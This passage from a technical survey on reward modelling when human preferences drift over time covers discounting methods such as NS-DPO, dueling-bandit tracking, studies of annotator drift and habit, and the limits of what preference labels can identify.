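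When preferences change abruptly, it makes more sense to look for the date of the change. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2022) divides time into periods of constant preferences separated by changes at unknown dates, and *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data* (2022) addresses how to find these dates. Small changes take many labels to detect. If a's share of the labels drops from 70% to 60% on a known date, a standard test at the 5% level needs about 360 labels on each side of that date for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and more if the date is unknown.

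The simplest approach is to keep a reward model that scores every response with one network and change how much each label counts during training.

### Discounting old labels

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this with non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO). Each training triplet needs a time step t as well. The present is time T, and the goal is to match preferences at T, a choice of target that raises its own questions. The method multiplies each label's contribution to the DPO loss by

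γ^(T − t − 1), where γ is between 0 and 1.

Labels from the latest step, T − 1, have a weight of 1. With γ = 0.95, the weight halves about every 13.5 steps, and labels from 99 steps earlier have a weight of 0.006. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. A developer could weight a separate reward model's loss in the same way.

Suppose the labels in the earlier example arrive evenly over 100 steps, with the change after step 30. With γ = 0.95, the early labels have only about 2% of the total weight, and the fitted gap is −0.93, close to the current gap of −1. A sliding window of 50 steps would give exactly −1 with enough labels. A window of 90 steps would include 20 of the early steps and give −0.32.

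Discounting also makes the estimate noisier. With γ = 0.95, 100 steps of labels contain only as much information as about 39 equally weighted steps, so the random error is about 60% larger. Son and colleagues split the error in the estimate into learning error, which comes from having a limited number of noisy labels, and tracking error, which comes from using labels that reflect older preferences. A smaller γ reduces tracking error but increases learning error.

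### How much data drift costs

To choose γ, one needs some limit on the drift. Son and colleagues describe preferences at each step by a list of d numbers, θ_t, similar to the weights on accuracy, brevity and warmth in the previous section. The variation budget B is an upper limit on the total distance these numbers move:

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ + ‖θ₃ − θ₂‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ B.

One jump of size 1 uses as much of the budget as ten steps of 0.1 in the same direction. A change that later reverses counts twice, once in each direction. The budget therefore limits the total drift but not its speed at any moment.

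Their theorem sets γ = 1 − √(B / (dT)), so more drift requires faster discounting. The theorem bounds the regret, which here means how much less expected reward the trained language model gets than the best one for current preferences. With n labels, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for standard methods that assume constant preferences.

The slower rate follows from the discounting. With the recommended γ, the number of steps that effectively count grows only as the square root of T. Random error shrinks as the square root of that number, and so as T to the power of 1/4. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times the data, compared with 4 times when preferences are constant.

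These figures apply only if the total drift stays the same as the dataset grows. That could hold if 16 times as many annotators work for the same six weeks, but probably not if the same team works 16 times as long, because their preferences would have more time to shift. The bound also grows with the square root of B, so doubling B means it takes 4 times the data to keep the same guarantee. If drift continues at a constant speed, a longer project doesn't improve the guarantee.

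Son and colleagues conclude that their rate matches that of stationary approaches. They are comparing it with a method for noisy labels that also achieves n^(−1/4), so the match doesn't mean that drift has no effect on the rate. The theorem also covers only language models of a simple mathematical form. It requires labels from every time step, a known budget B, and a single set of preference numbers behind the best language model at each step. Nobody has measured B for a group of annotators.

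### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO on an artificial problem with preferences described by 8 numbers and 20 labels in each of 100 steps. The preferences stayed constant for 33 steps, turned gradually for the next 33, and then stayed constant again. NS-DPO and a sliding window both ended up much more accurate than ordinary DPO. NS-DPO reached its final accuracy in fewer training steps than the sliding window and was less sensitive to its setting, with accuracy above 80% for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97. The budget in this problem is about 3.14, so the theorem's recommended γ would be about 0.94.

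They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model on three datasets with simulated drift. They measured how accurately the trained model's implied rewards matched current preferences.

| Dataset | Simulated drift | Accuracy of NS-DPO compared with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions on global issues | Gradual, from US opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | Above 60%, against about 55% |
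| UltraFeedback | Abrupt, from the labels of one reward model to those of another | Up to about 20 points higher after large, late changes |
| Harmlessness prompts from HH-RLHF | Abrupt or gradual, from a helpfulness score to a safety score | More than 10 points higher after gradual drift |

NS-DPO's largest gains over DPO came when most labels changed near the end of the data. If the change comes at step 81 of 100, only 20% of the labels reflect current preferences, so ordinary DPO mostly learns the old ones. With γ = 0.95, NS-DPO gives those labels about 65% of the weight. When there was no drift, NS-DPO did as well as DPO.

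Son and colleagues also tried leaving the weights alone and writing the time step into the prompt, from which a language model could in principle learn how preferences had changed. This did little better than ordinary DPO on the survey questions.

These experiments show that discounting works when preferences change in the way it assumes, but not that annotators' preferences do change that way. The labels came from reward models and national survey results, and the researchers assigned the time steps, so the experiments didn't measure any real annotator's drift. In the abrupt version of the HH-RLHF test, the researchers also set γ with a formula that uses the true date of the change. The formula gives 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. A developer who knew the date could drop the older labels instead.

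The simulated changes were also large. On UltraFeedback, they flipped between 50% and 100% of the labels, and NS-DPO did about as well as DPO when 70% or fewer flipped. By comparison, the declines in hate speech and offensive language labels over a batch of tweets, described earlier, were under 5 percentage points.

When the drift is small, discounting can make the estimate worse. Suppose a's share of the labels falls from 70% to 65% halfway through the data. Ignoring the change gives a gap of 0.73 instead of the current 0.62. Discounting with γ = 0.95 removes most of this error but adds noise, so its average squared error is lower only if the pair has more than about 560 labels. A reward model shares information across similar pairs, so it may need fewer labels on each one, but the same trade-off applies.

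### Tracking preferences while still asking

NS-DPO learns from a fixed dataset, but a developer who is still collecting labels can choose new comparisons as preferences change. Researchers study this as a dueling bandit problem, in which an algorithm picks two of K options in each of T rounds and learns which one a person prefers. Its regret depends on how much worse the two options are than the best one in that round.

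*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2021) measures drift either by counting the rounds in which preferences change or by adding up the sizes of the changes. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) gives regret rates for both measures. With K options and T rounds, total regret grows roughly as √(KLT) if preferences change L times, and as V^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3) if the sizes of the changes add up to V.

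Starting over after each change would give the first formula. When preferences are constant, regret over T rounds grows as √(KT). If L changes split the time into roughly L stretches of T/L rounds, each stretch adds regret of √(KT/L), for a total of √(KLT). Halving the average regret per round takes 4 times as many rounds if the number of changes is fixed, and 8 times as many if the total variation is fixed. The algorithms behind these early results needed the value of L or V in advance.

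Many changes in preference don't matter to a developer. Annotators could keep changing their minds about two poor responses without affecting which response is best. *ANACONDA* (2022) therefore considers measures that count only changes in the best option, or only those severe enough to matter. A shift is significant if, at some point since the last significant shift, each option has done badly enough that sticking with it would have seriously hurt results.

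Suk and Agarwal asked whether an algorithm could achieve low regret whenever significant shifts are rare, without knowing how many there are. They found that this is impossible in general, even if every round has an option that beats all the others. Their counterexample has three responses. In some rounds, people always choose response 1 over response 3, and very slightly prefer 1 to 2 and 2 to 3. In other rounds, these preferences are reversed. If a coin toss decides which applies in each round, every comparison comes out 50–50. Response 2 is always close enough to the best one to be safe, but an algorithm can't identify it from the labels. In the worst case, average regret stays at 1/8 or more per round, however long the algorithm runs.

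The Bradley-Terry model rules out this example because its reward gaps add up. If 1 is barely better than 2, and 2 is barely better than 3, then 1 can't beat 3 every time. Suk and Agarwal prove that low regret is possible under two conditions on the choice probabilities, and the Bradley-Terry model satisfies both. Developers could therefore track significant shifts even if rewards change often, as long as annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model at each moment.

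Any algorithm that tracks changing preferences has to keep receiving feedback. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an assistant whose user changes preferences a limited number of times. If the assistant asks questions only when it is unsure, its mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of tasks, because after a change it is still confident in the old preferences and doesn't ask. If the user corrects it after each mistake, it makes at most about one mistake per change. This limit assumes that a correction always reveals the right action. A single preference label is much noisier, so a reward model would need many new labels to detect a change.

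Retraining the reward model after every change in preferences would be slow. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a model that infers the current reward from a few recent comparisons given as input. The choices alone are not enough to infer it, so the method also uses how long people took to respond.

### How real people's preferences move

The best test of the recency assumption so far is *Moral Change or Noise?*, in which Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analyzed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the sides and the order of the patients' features shuffled.

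People departed from their own usual answer about 6% of the time on the easiest comparisons and up to 20% on harder ones. At those rates, someone with stable preferences who labeled the same comparison twice would give conflicting labels 11% to 32% of the time. The upper end is similar to the conflict rates for language tasks, which noise alone could therefore explain.

To look for drift, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and measured how often that person's models agreed, after correcting for chance. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, which noise around a fixed preference wouldn't cause. But the correlation was weak (−0.12).

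Drift mattered most for the 153 people who were least consistent by both measures. When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for this group increased with the number of comparisons since training. The increase was clear for three of the four training sessions and borderline for the other. The increase was smaller for everyone else. Giving recent labels more weight might therefore help with some annotators and do little for others, but the study didn't test this.

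It is also unclear whether the later choices are better. Many of the more consistent people relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and taken a shortcut, in which case a developer would want to give their later labels less weight. Or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case the later labels should get more. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the choices alone aren't enough to tell which happened, and that reweighting methods like NS-DPO suit legitimate changes of mind but not noise from fatigue.

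Over longer periods, preferences may move in jumps. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks about everyday preferences, such as food and planning. Before a new experience they had planned, participants rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least 3 points on a 7-point scale. Some of this is probably rating noise, since the figure doesn't subtract how much ratings would have moved without the event. But if most events change preferences little and a few change them a lot, change-point detection would fit better than steady discounting.

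Li and colleagues then tested whether language models detect such changes. They simulated users who mention a life event without saying how it changed their preferences, and asked 25 models to pick the response that the user would now prefer. The best model was right 52.8% of the time, and all 25 chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points for two of the newest models. This result and the failure of time steps in the prompt both suggest that a model given the history won't necessarily infer the current preference.

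Another approach is to update on surprising labels rather than merely recent ones. *SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) adapts a language model to one person's writing by training only on texts that the current personalized version predicts poorly relative to the original model. The score used to select texts also includes a term that filters out garbled text. Training on the selected texts worked 8.0% better than training on all of them.

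Kim and Kim's data also show how hard it is to identify drift in real records. They divided each person's product reviews into five periods and found that the first and last differed 2.2 to 4.3 times as much as random samples of the same person's reviews, depending on the measure. For abstracts of research papers, the range was 1.9 to 7.1. But people review different products and study different topics over time, and Kim and Kim caution that not every difference is a change in preference.

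### When the latest labels are the wrong ones

Giving recent labels more weight makes sense when public opinion changes. If a news story makes a joke tasteless, annotators' earlier labels for the joke are out of date, and there is no reason to expect their old view to return a week later. NS-DPO's survey experiment simulated this kind of change.

If people tire as they work, discounting gives the most weight to the worst labels. Suppose the true reward gap is 0.85, but fatigue halves the reliability parameter in the second half of the work. Equal weights give a fitted gap of 0.63, while discounting with γ = 0.95 over 100 steps gives 0.45, which is further from the true gap. A developer would do better here to give the early labels more weight, but the formula for γ doesn't show whether annotators are tiring.

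Drift is even harder to handle when it resets, as when an annotator's standards shift during each session and return to normal overnight. If every session lasts 20 steps, discounting with γ = 0.95 from the end of the last session raises the share of weight on labels from the second half of a session from 50% to 63%. This moves the model toward the annotator's end-of-session standards, although the annotator will start the next day with the original ones. Smoothing over several days wouldn't help either, because it would average the two standards together and show no trend.

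Preferences can also return after a longer absence. *CAPTURE* (2026), a benchmark for personalized assistants, includes simulated users who alternate between two earlier preferences and others who hold different preferences in different domains. In both cases, an old label can become right again after discounting has removed nearly all its weight.

A reward model could handle session effects if it also tracked time within each session. Its reward would be r(a; t, s), where t is the date and s is the time since the session began. The date would capture changes in public opinion, and s would capture shifts that reset between sessions. Developers could then estimate the scores that a fresh annotator would give today. But this model would still treat two annotators alike if both had been working for 40 minutes, even if one had been reading cautious refusals and the other long, chatty answers.

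## Reward models that depend on the annotator's history

Suppose two annotators start work at the same time, and each compares 40 pairs of responses in 40 minutes. One reads only short answers and the other only long ones. If a reward model's only inputs besides the responses are the date and the time since the session began, it has to predict the same choice for both annotators on any given pair.

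A history-dependent reward model uses the annotator's history h in place of the clock:

P(a chosen over b | h) = σ(r(a; h) − r(b; h)).

If only the number of earlier comparisons mattered, a history-dependent reward model would reduce to a model of time within the session. Otherwise, the model's input must include what the annotator read and chose.

The general formula cannot be used as it stands because almost no two histories are the same. Even if every annotator saw the same 200 pairs in the same order, there would be 2^200 (about 10^60) possible sequences of choices. No dataset could be large enough to estimate a separate reward for each one, so a practical model has to reduce the history to a short summary.

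### Whose history?

Researchers call a reward non-Markovian when it depends on more than the current situation and action. Most work on such rewards deals with the history of the behavior being judged, not the annotator's history.

*Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) gives the example of an agent hunting for treasure. Visiting a certain jeweler earns a reward of 35 if the agent has found a map, hired a guide and reached the treasure, but earns nothing if the agent has just sold the map to a rival jeweler. The paper represents these rules with a Mealy machine, a small set of states in which each new observation triggers a reward and a move to the next state. The reward depends on the agent's history and is unaffected by what an annotator watched earlier.

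The equivalent for a chatbot is the conversation so far. A joke may suit the first turn but not the fifth, after the user has mentioned a death in the family. Standard reward models can already account for this, because the conversation is part of the prompt. But their input doesn't include the other users' conversations that the annotator read that morning.

One model could represent either kind of history. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, consider a person who watches an agent act step by step and then gives the whole sequence a score. They add a hidden state k, which changes with each step:

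score = sum over steps of R(situation, action, k), where new k = δ(old k, situation, action).

The learning algorithm has to estimate both the reward R and the updating rule δ. Early and colleagues note that k could be a fact about the environment missing from the recorded situation, or something in the evaluator's mind, such as a mood or a tendency to overweight the best and last moments. The mathematics is the same in both cases.

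Their experiments tested only the environmental kind. A known formula supplied the scores in five simulated tasks, so no people took part. In the Timer task, the agent loses a point for each step it spends in a treasure zone during the first 50 steps and gains a point per step there afterwards, so the only history the model needs is how many steps have passed. In the Key task, the treasure is worth nothing until the agent has collected a key, so the model has to track where the agent has been.

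Early and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries a list of numbers from one step to the next. On the Key task, the average squared error in the predicted total score was 7.76 for a model without memory and 0.39 for the LSTM that did best across the tasks. That LSTM also tolerated enough noise that, on nearly every measure, at least 30% of the scores had to be swapped before it did as badly as the memoryless model did with perfect scores.

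This setup would need two changes to describe an annotator. It resets the hidden state to the same value at the start of each sequence, so a whole labeling session would have to be treated as one sequence for anything to carry over between items. It also assumes that the hidden state does not affect what happens next, which is false when annotators label a conversation turn by turn, because their choice determines the next pair they see.

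### Summarizing what an annotator has seen

The shortest summary of an annotator's history is the previous item. Mathur and colleagues used a summary of this kind when they predicted each crowd worker's label from the one before. Such a summary can't represent effects that build up slowly, because an annotator who has read 50 long answers and then a short one looks the same as one who has read only short ones.

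A running average keeps more of the past in a single number:

m_new = αm_old + (1 − α)q.

Here m is the quality the annotator has become used to, and q is the quality of the latest item. For a comparison, q could be the average quality of the two responses. The persistence α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0, only the previous item counts. At α = 0.9, an item's influence halves about every 6.6 items.

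Suppose two annotators both start at m = 5 with α = 0.9. If one labels ten pairs of quality 8 and the other labels ten pairs of quality 2, the first becomes used to a quality of 6.95 and the second to 3.05. A model could also keep a separate running average for each feature of the responses, such as length or formality.

The most flexible option is to let a network learn how to summarize the annotator's history, as Early and colleagues did. The network might learn, for example, that a shocking item affects later labels for longer than a dull one. But it needs more data than a running average does, and its hidden state is harder to interpret.

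Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, studies a person who plans consumption over time and whose tastes depend on the past. Two histories can share one state if the current circumstances are the same, the person is indifferent between the histories under every possible future plan, and both conditions still hold after the same next step is added to each history. Haskell proves that merging all such histories gives the smallest summary of the past from which the person's preferences can still be calculated step by step.

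For annotators, the corresponding rule would be to merge two histories if they lead to the same choice probabilities on every later sequence of pairs. If an annotator's only quirk is trying to even out left and right choices, the model needs to track only the difference between the two counts. For an annotator who follows the running-average equation, it needs to track only m.

Haskell's result is purely theoretical and assumes that people's present preferences agree with their later ones. This assumption may not hold for annotators who unexpectedly revise their criteria. Haskell also separates memory that affects beliefs from memory that affects tastes, but only under further conditions. The distinction matters in labeling because an annotator who reads several answers with invented citations may come to distrust citations without caring any less about accuracy.

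### Why a shifting standard moves ratings but not choices

Economists often assume that people judge what they have against what they are used to. In the additive version that Haskell describes, the value of consumption depends on its difference from the habit level. For an annotator, the simplest equivalent is

r(a; h) = q(a) − m.

Suppose response a has quality 6 and response b has quality 5. The annotator who is used to 6.95 scores them −0.95 and −1.95, while the one who is used to 3.05 scores them 2.95 and 1.95. Their ratings of the same response differ by 3.9 points. But when they compare the two responses, the standard cancels:

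(q(a) − m) − (q(b) − m) = q(a) − q(b) = 1.

Both annotators therefore choose option a 73% of the time. If an annotator's history raises or lowers all their scores equally, it changes their ratings but not their choices. For instance, the assimilation that Mathur and colleagues found in translation ratings might disappear if people compared translations instead.

The cancellation also affects how developers build the model. If the network takes a summary of the annotator's history and only adds its effect to each response's score, that effect drops out of the training objective, and comparison data cannot adjust it. The history can influence predicted choices only if it interacts with the content of the responses or enters the formula separately, as a side bias does.

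A standard can still affect choices if it does more than shift the scores. Haskell also describes a ratio version of habit, in which value depends on consumption divided by the habit level. If r(a; h) = q(a) / m, the gap in the example becomes 1 / m, and the annotator with the high standard chooses response a 54% of the time, compared with 58% for the one with the low standard. The standard now acts as a reliability parameter, equal to 1 / m, so it can't change which response scores higher. Nor can it do so in any other formula where the score depends on a single quality and always rises with it.

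The cancellation can also fail if the standard moves while the annotator is reading a pair. Suppose annotators judge a against the old standard, update the standard, and then judge b against the new one. With the additive formula, the gap becomes

q(a) − q(b) + (1 − α)(q(a) − m).

The last term is a side bias that depends on the annotator's history. If both responses have quality 6, the annotator accustomed to quality 3.05 gives the first response an advantage of about 0.3 and picks it 57% of the time. The annotator accustomed to 6.95 picks it 48% of the time. If developers randomize the order of the responses, m drops out of the average gap.

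A more general formula shows all the ways that history can affect a comparison. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the features of a response, such as accuracy and length, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be their weights. Then

P(a chosen over b | h) = σ(β(h) × [w₁(h)(x₁(a) − x₁(b)) + w₂(h)(x₂(a) − x₂(b)) + …] + c(h)),

where β is the reliability parameter and c is the bias toward the side on which a appears.

| What the history changes | Effect on ratings | Effect on comparisons |
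|---|---|---|
| A standard applied equally to all responses | All ratings shift | None |
| Reliability parameter β | Ratings follow quality more or less closely | The gap grows or shrinks but keeps its direction |
| Side bias c | None when items appear alone | One side gains, which can reverse a small gap |
| Weights on features | Some kinds of response gain and others lose | The gap can reverse, whichever side each response is on |

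### When history changes the weights

Suppose response A leads response B by 1 in accuracy and by 2 in length. With a weight of 1 on accuracy and w on length, the reward gap is

1 × 1 + w × 2.

If the annotator likes detail and w is 0.5, the gap is +2 and they choose A 88% of the time. If they have grown tired of long answers and w is −1, the gap is −1 and they choose A 27% of the time.

A running average can relate this change to what the annotator has read. Let L be the recent share of long answers, updated with α = 0.9, and let the weight be w = 0.5 − 1.5L. An annotator who starts at L = 0 and reads only long answers starts to favor B after 11 pairs, when L passes two-thirds. After 40 pairs, the weight is close to −1. Four consecutive pairs of short answers would then make the annotator favor A again.

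Of the two annotators at 9:40, the one who has read short answers has a gap of +2, and the one who has read long answers has a gap of about −1. If they contribute equal numbers of labels, 57% of the labels favor A, and a model that takes only the time as input learns a gap of about 0.3, which describes neither annotator. Narrower time windows don't help, since the two disagree at the same moment.

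A change in an annotator's weights isn't necessarily a mistake. After reading 40 long answers, an annotator may have a more accurate sense of how tiresome they are.

To fit such a model, developers would go through each annotator's labels in order, update the running averages after every pair, and let each weight depend on those averages. With five features, letting every weight depend on every average adds only 25 parameters plus α. But developers can't shuffle the labels before calculating the averages, and they need to know who gave each label and what else that person saw.

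### Habit and persistent taste in economics

Economists have studied history-dependent choice for decades, mostly to explain spending. In models of habit formation, past consumption changes what people want now. *By Force of Habit* (2020) describes a version in which past choices alter the utility of each option, and the effect fades with time. People choose by a logistic rule with an "intensity of choice" that plays the same role as the reliability parameter. If memory lasts long enough, a person can end up choosing the same option forever, even if another is objectively better.

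The longer an annotator's past choices affect the reward, the harder a habit is to break. Suppose again that each choice of a formal answer adds 0.4 to the reward of later ones, but that this bonus shrinks to α times its size after every comparison. In a long run of formal choices, the bonuses add up to 0.4 / (1 − α). With α = 0.5, the total is 0.8, and the annotator picks a formal answer over an equally good chatty one 69% of the time. With a longer memory, α = 0.9, the total is 4 and the share rises to 98%.

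In *A Taste for Variety* (2024), by contrast, an action becomes less rewarding the more often a person uses it, and the best plan is to rotate among actions in a regular cycle. An annotator who tires of a style would fit this model better. A reward model could cover both cases with one coefficient, positive for habit and negative for boredom.

Applying either model to labeling requires deciding what counts as consumption. A shopper consumes only what they buy, but an annotator reads both the chosen response and the rejected one. Both responses should enter the running average if familiarity drives the change in preferences, but only the chosen one should if the change comes from the act of choosing.

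In dynamic random utility models, choices depend on history for a different reason. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, assume that people know their own tastes at each moment but the analyst doesn't. Tastes can change at random but usually persist to some degree. Someone who voted Republican in 2016 is more likely to vote Republican in 2020 than someone who voted Democrat, because the first vote reveals a lasting preference, even if casting it did nothing to change that preference.

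In the two-period version, the probability of choosing c after having chosen a is

P(c has the highest utility now | a had the highest utility before).

*Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) extends the idea to continuous time, where each observed choice updates the analyst's estimate of the person's current tastes. *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior* (Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues, 2023) reports an application in which a dynamic random utility model could explain a population's behavior but the standard model of a person maximizing a fixed utility could not.

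Frick and colleagues show that their model restricts the kinds of history dependence that can occur. Suppose some shoppers choose between brands x and y, while similar shoppers also have a third brand, z, which attracts only people who would otherwise have bought y. The buyers of x are then the same kind of people in both groups, so their later choices should follow the same pattern. The basic model therefore rules out mere-exposure effects, in which just seeing z changes what the buyers of x want next. It also assumes that past choices don't influence current tastes, though Frick and colleagues discuss an extension that allows for habit.

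An annotator's past choices could improve a reward model's predictions even if labeling never changed anyone's preferences. It is a separate question whether the labels are enough to tell lasting differences between people from habit.

### Models fitted to people's choices

*Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu, Biyik and colleagues, 2019) is the closest attempt to fit a history-dependent reward to people's comparisons, and it concerns driving. The approach assumes that a person has a few modes, such as calm and impatient, each with its own weights on speed, distance from other cars and similar features. A driver who has just been cut off may switch to the impatient mode and care more about speed. The thesis *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes the approach in detail.

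Each question has three parts. The person watches a clip of a car in traffic, chooses between two ways the drive could continue, and then chooses between two continuations of the option they picked. With two modes, the model gives the probability of being in mode 1 for the next choice as

e^(θ₁·x) / (e^(θ₁·x) + e^(θ₂·x)),

where x lists the features of the clip the person has just watched or chosen. The algorithm learns the weights for each mode along with θ₁ and θ₂, which determine how people switch. In this version, the summary of the history is only the previous clip. The opening clip of each question is supposed to reset the person's mode, so nothing carries over between questions.

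In simulations, the algorithm recovered the weights of both modes even when the simulated users made noisy choices, though it was slower to learn the rule for switching. In a test with ten people, participants rated driving that was optimal under their learned weights higher than driving based on altered or random weights. But each person's two learned modes were almost the same, with average rewards that differed by only 6% to 12%. Ratings did not depend significantly on the mode, and the thesis calls the evidence on whether preferences changed with other drivers' behavior inconclusive. It suggests that legal driving leaves little room for different styles, and that a simulator may not make people angry enough to change their preferences.

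Even a clear effect would have been hard to apply to labeling. The second choice continues from the first, so both the traffic and the viewer's mood have changed, and their effects are hard to separate. The concern in chatbot labeling is that one user's conversation might affect how an annotator judges the next user's. The reset at the start of each question was meant to prevent this kind of carry-over.

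Nobody appears to have fitted a history-dependent reward model to the sequences in which annotators compared chatbot responses. Mathur and colleagues fitted the simplest kind of history effect to sequences of crowd labels, but they did so to measure a bias in the labels, not to learn a reward.

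## What the labels cannot tell apart

Even if a company kept the records needed to fit such a model, with every annotator's full sequence of pairs, choices and dates, two quite different accounts of its annotators could fit every possible set of labels equally well. When preferences are fixed, the Bradley-Terry model leaves only a harmless constant for each prompt undetermined. When preferences can depend on the date or on an annotator's history, the labels leave much more undetermined, including some things that affect which responses a developer would reward.

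### A change common to all responses

Suppose annotators choose response a over response b 73% of the time in January and 50% of the time in March. The reward gap has fallen from 1 to 0, but annotators may have gone off a or warmed to b. If r_t is the reward at date t, adding any number c_t to the rewards of all responses to the prompt leaves every gap, and so every choice probability, as it was. A developer who wants to plot one response's reward over time has to pick a convention first, and the plot depends on it:

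| Convention | Reward of a, January to March | Reward of b, January to March | What seems to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| b always has reward 0 | 1 to 0 | 0 to 0 | Annotators went off a |
| a always has reward 0 | 0 to 0 | −1 to 0 | Annotators warmed to b |
| The two rewards sum to 0 | 0.5 to 0 | −0.5 to 0 | Some of each |

The change in the gap is real under all three conventions. The change in a's own reward is not something the labels can settle.

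Son and colleagues need a convention because their theorem about NS-DPO, the method that discounts old labels, measures how far the estimated preference numbers are from the true ones. They assume that the numbers sum to zero at every time step. If each response has its own number, this is the convention in the last row of the table, and no label could support or contradict it. It also makes the measured drift as small as possible, with the two rewards moving a total distance of 0.71 rather than the 1 they move under the other conventions. The variation budget B, which limits this distance, therefore depends partly on the convention.

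Assuming that the numbers sum to zero is more restrictive when they are weights on features such as accuracy and length. Adding 1 to every weight then usually changes the gaps in reward between responses, so the change can be detected from the labels, and the assumption excludes annotators who put a positive weight on every feature. Son and colleagues' own simulation violates it, because the weights start as (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), which sum to 4, and never sum to zero afterwards. NS-DPO still worked because the labels in that simulation determine the weights without any such assumption.

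Effects of history can be invisible in the same way. Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2026), in *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models*, study repeated choices such as households' soft drink purchases. They point out that if a past choice makes every current option more attractive by the same amount, the choice probabilities don't change.

### Less care or weaker preferences

If the share of annotators choosing a over b falls from 70% to 60%, their preference for a may have weakened, or they may be paying less attention. The labels depend only on the product of the reliability parameter β and the reward gap, so either explanation could fit. The gap could have shrunk from 0.85 to about 0.4 while β stayed at 1, or β could have fallen to about 0.5 while the gap stayed the same. A developer will attribute the fall to preferences if they hold β fixed, or to attention if they hold the rewards fixed.

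Labels on several pairs narrow this down a little. Suppose another pair used to split 90–10. If β has halved for all comparisons, that pair should now split 75–25. If it still splits 90–10, declining care can't fully explain the change, because it would have shrunk the log-odds of both pairs by the same factor. If it splits 75–25, the cause is still ambiguous, since annotators' preferences may have weakened on all pairs. The test also fails if attention declines more on some pairs than on others, such as those with long responses.

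Multiplying a single reward by a positive number leaves the order of preference the same, which is why Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this kind of ambiguity unproblematic. But the inferred order can change if the multiplier changes partway through a dataset. Suppose annotators compare a with b early on, when their reliability β is 1, and compare c with b later, when β is 0.5. If a's true lead over b is 0.85 and c's is 1.2, the labels imply leads of 0.85 and 0.6. A model that assumes constant β then ranks a above c, although c is better. Lower reliability never reverses a direct comparison, but it can reverse a ranking inferred from separate comparisons, as it does here.

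### One order for everyone

Suppose all annotators label the same 200 pairs in the same order, and each pair belongs to a different prompt. Everyone then reads the same 119 pairs before pair 120. If that reading affects their preferences, it affects everyone's judgment of pair 120 in the same way, so the history-dependent gap r(a; h) − r(b; h) has a single value, say 0.85. A static model that assigns rewards of 0.85 to a and 0 to b predicts the same labels. The same construction works for the other 199 pairs, so some static reward always fits as well as the history-dependent one.

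Adding annotators makes the estimate of 0.85 more precise, but it can't show what the gap would have been without the first 119 pairs. It might still have been 0.85, or it might have been 2 before the 119 long answers reduced it by 1.15. For the same reason, averaging the ratings of fifteen workers who saw the translations in the same order did little to remove the carry-over effect in Mathur and colleagues' data.

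The construction can fail if the pairs form cycles, because a static reward can fit the gaps only if they sum to zero around every cycle. A misfit would show that the static Bradley-Terry model is wrong, but not that history caused the misfit.

A real reward model can't set the score gap for each pair independently, since one network scores all the responses. If annotators favor long answers in the first 100 pairs and short ones in the last 100, a static network might fit badly. But if the pairs were labeled in only one order, the developer couldn't conclude that the annotators had changed, because the later pairs also differ in content. Their prompts might call for shorter answers in some way the network has missed.

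When annotators' own choices affect their preferences, two people who have read the same 119 pairs in the same order can have different histories, because they may have chosen differently. A static model can still match the share of annotators who choose option a in each pair, but it may not match how each person's labels are correlated across pairs. Those correlations could be evidence of a habit, but they also appear when annotators simply have different preferences from one another.

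### Habit or lasting differences between people

Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, examined this problem in data on married women's employment. Women who had worked in the past were more likely to work later. Working might have changed their skills or preferences, which Heckman calls true state dependence. Or some women may have been more inclined to work all along, so that past work predicts later work without affecting it, which he calls spurious state dependence.

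Heckman explains the possibilities with urns of red and black balls. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from their own urn and puts it back. Drawing red could stand for an annotator choosing the more formal of two answers.

- **Identical urns.** Everyone has the same mix of balls, and past draws predict nothing.
- **Different urns.** Each person's mix is different but never changes. Someone who has drawn red before probably has a redder urn and is more likely to draw red again.
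- **Urns that respond to draws.** Everyone starts with the same mix, but each red draw adds more red balls. This is a habit.
- **Urns that change on their own.** After each draw, someone replaces a random portion of the balls, whatever the draw was. Past draws still help to predict the next one, but less so as time passes.

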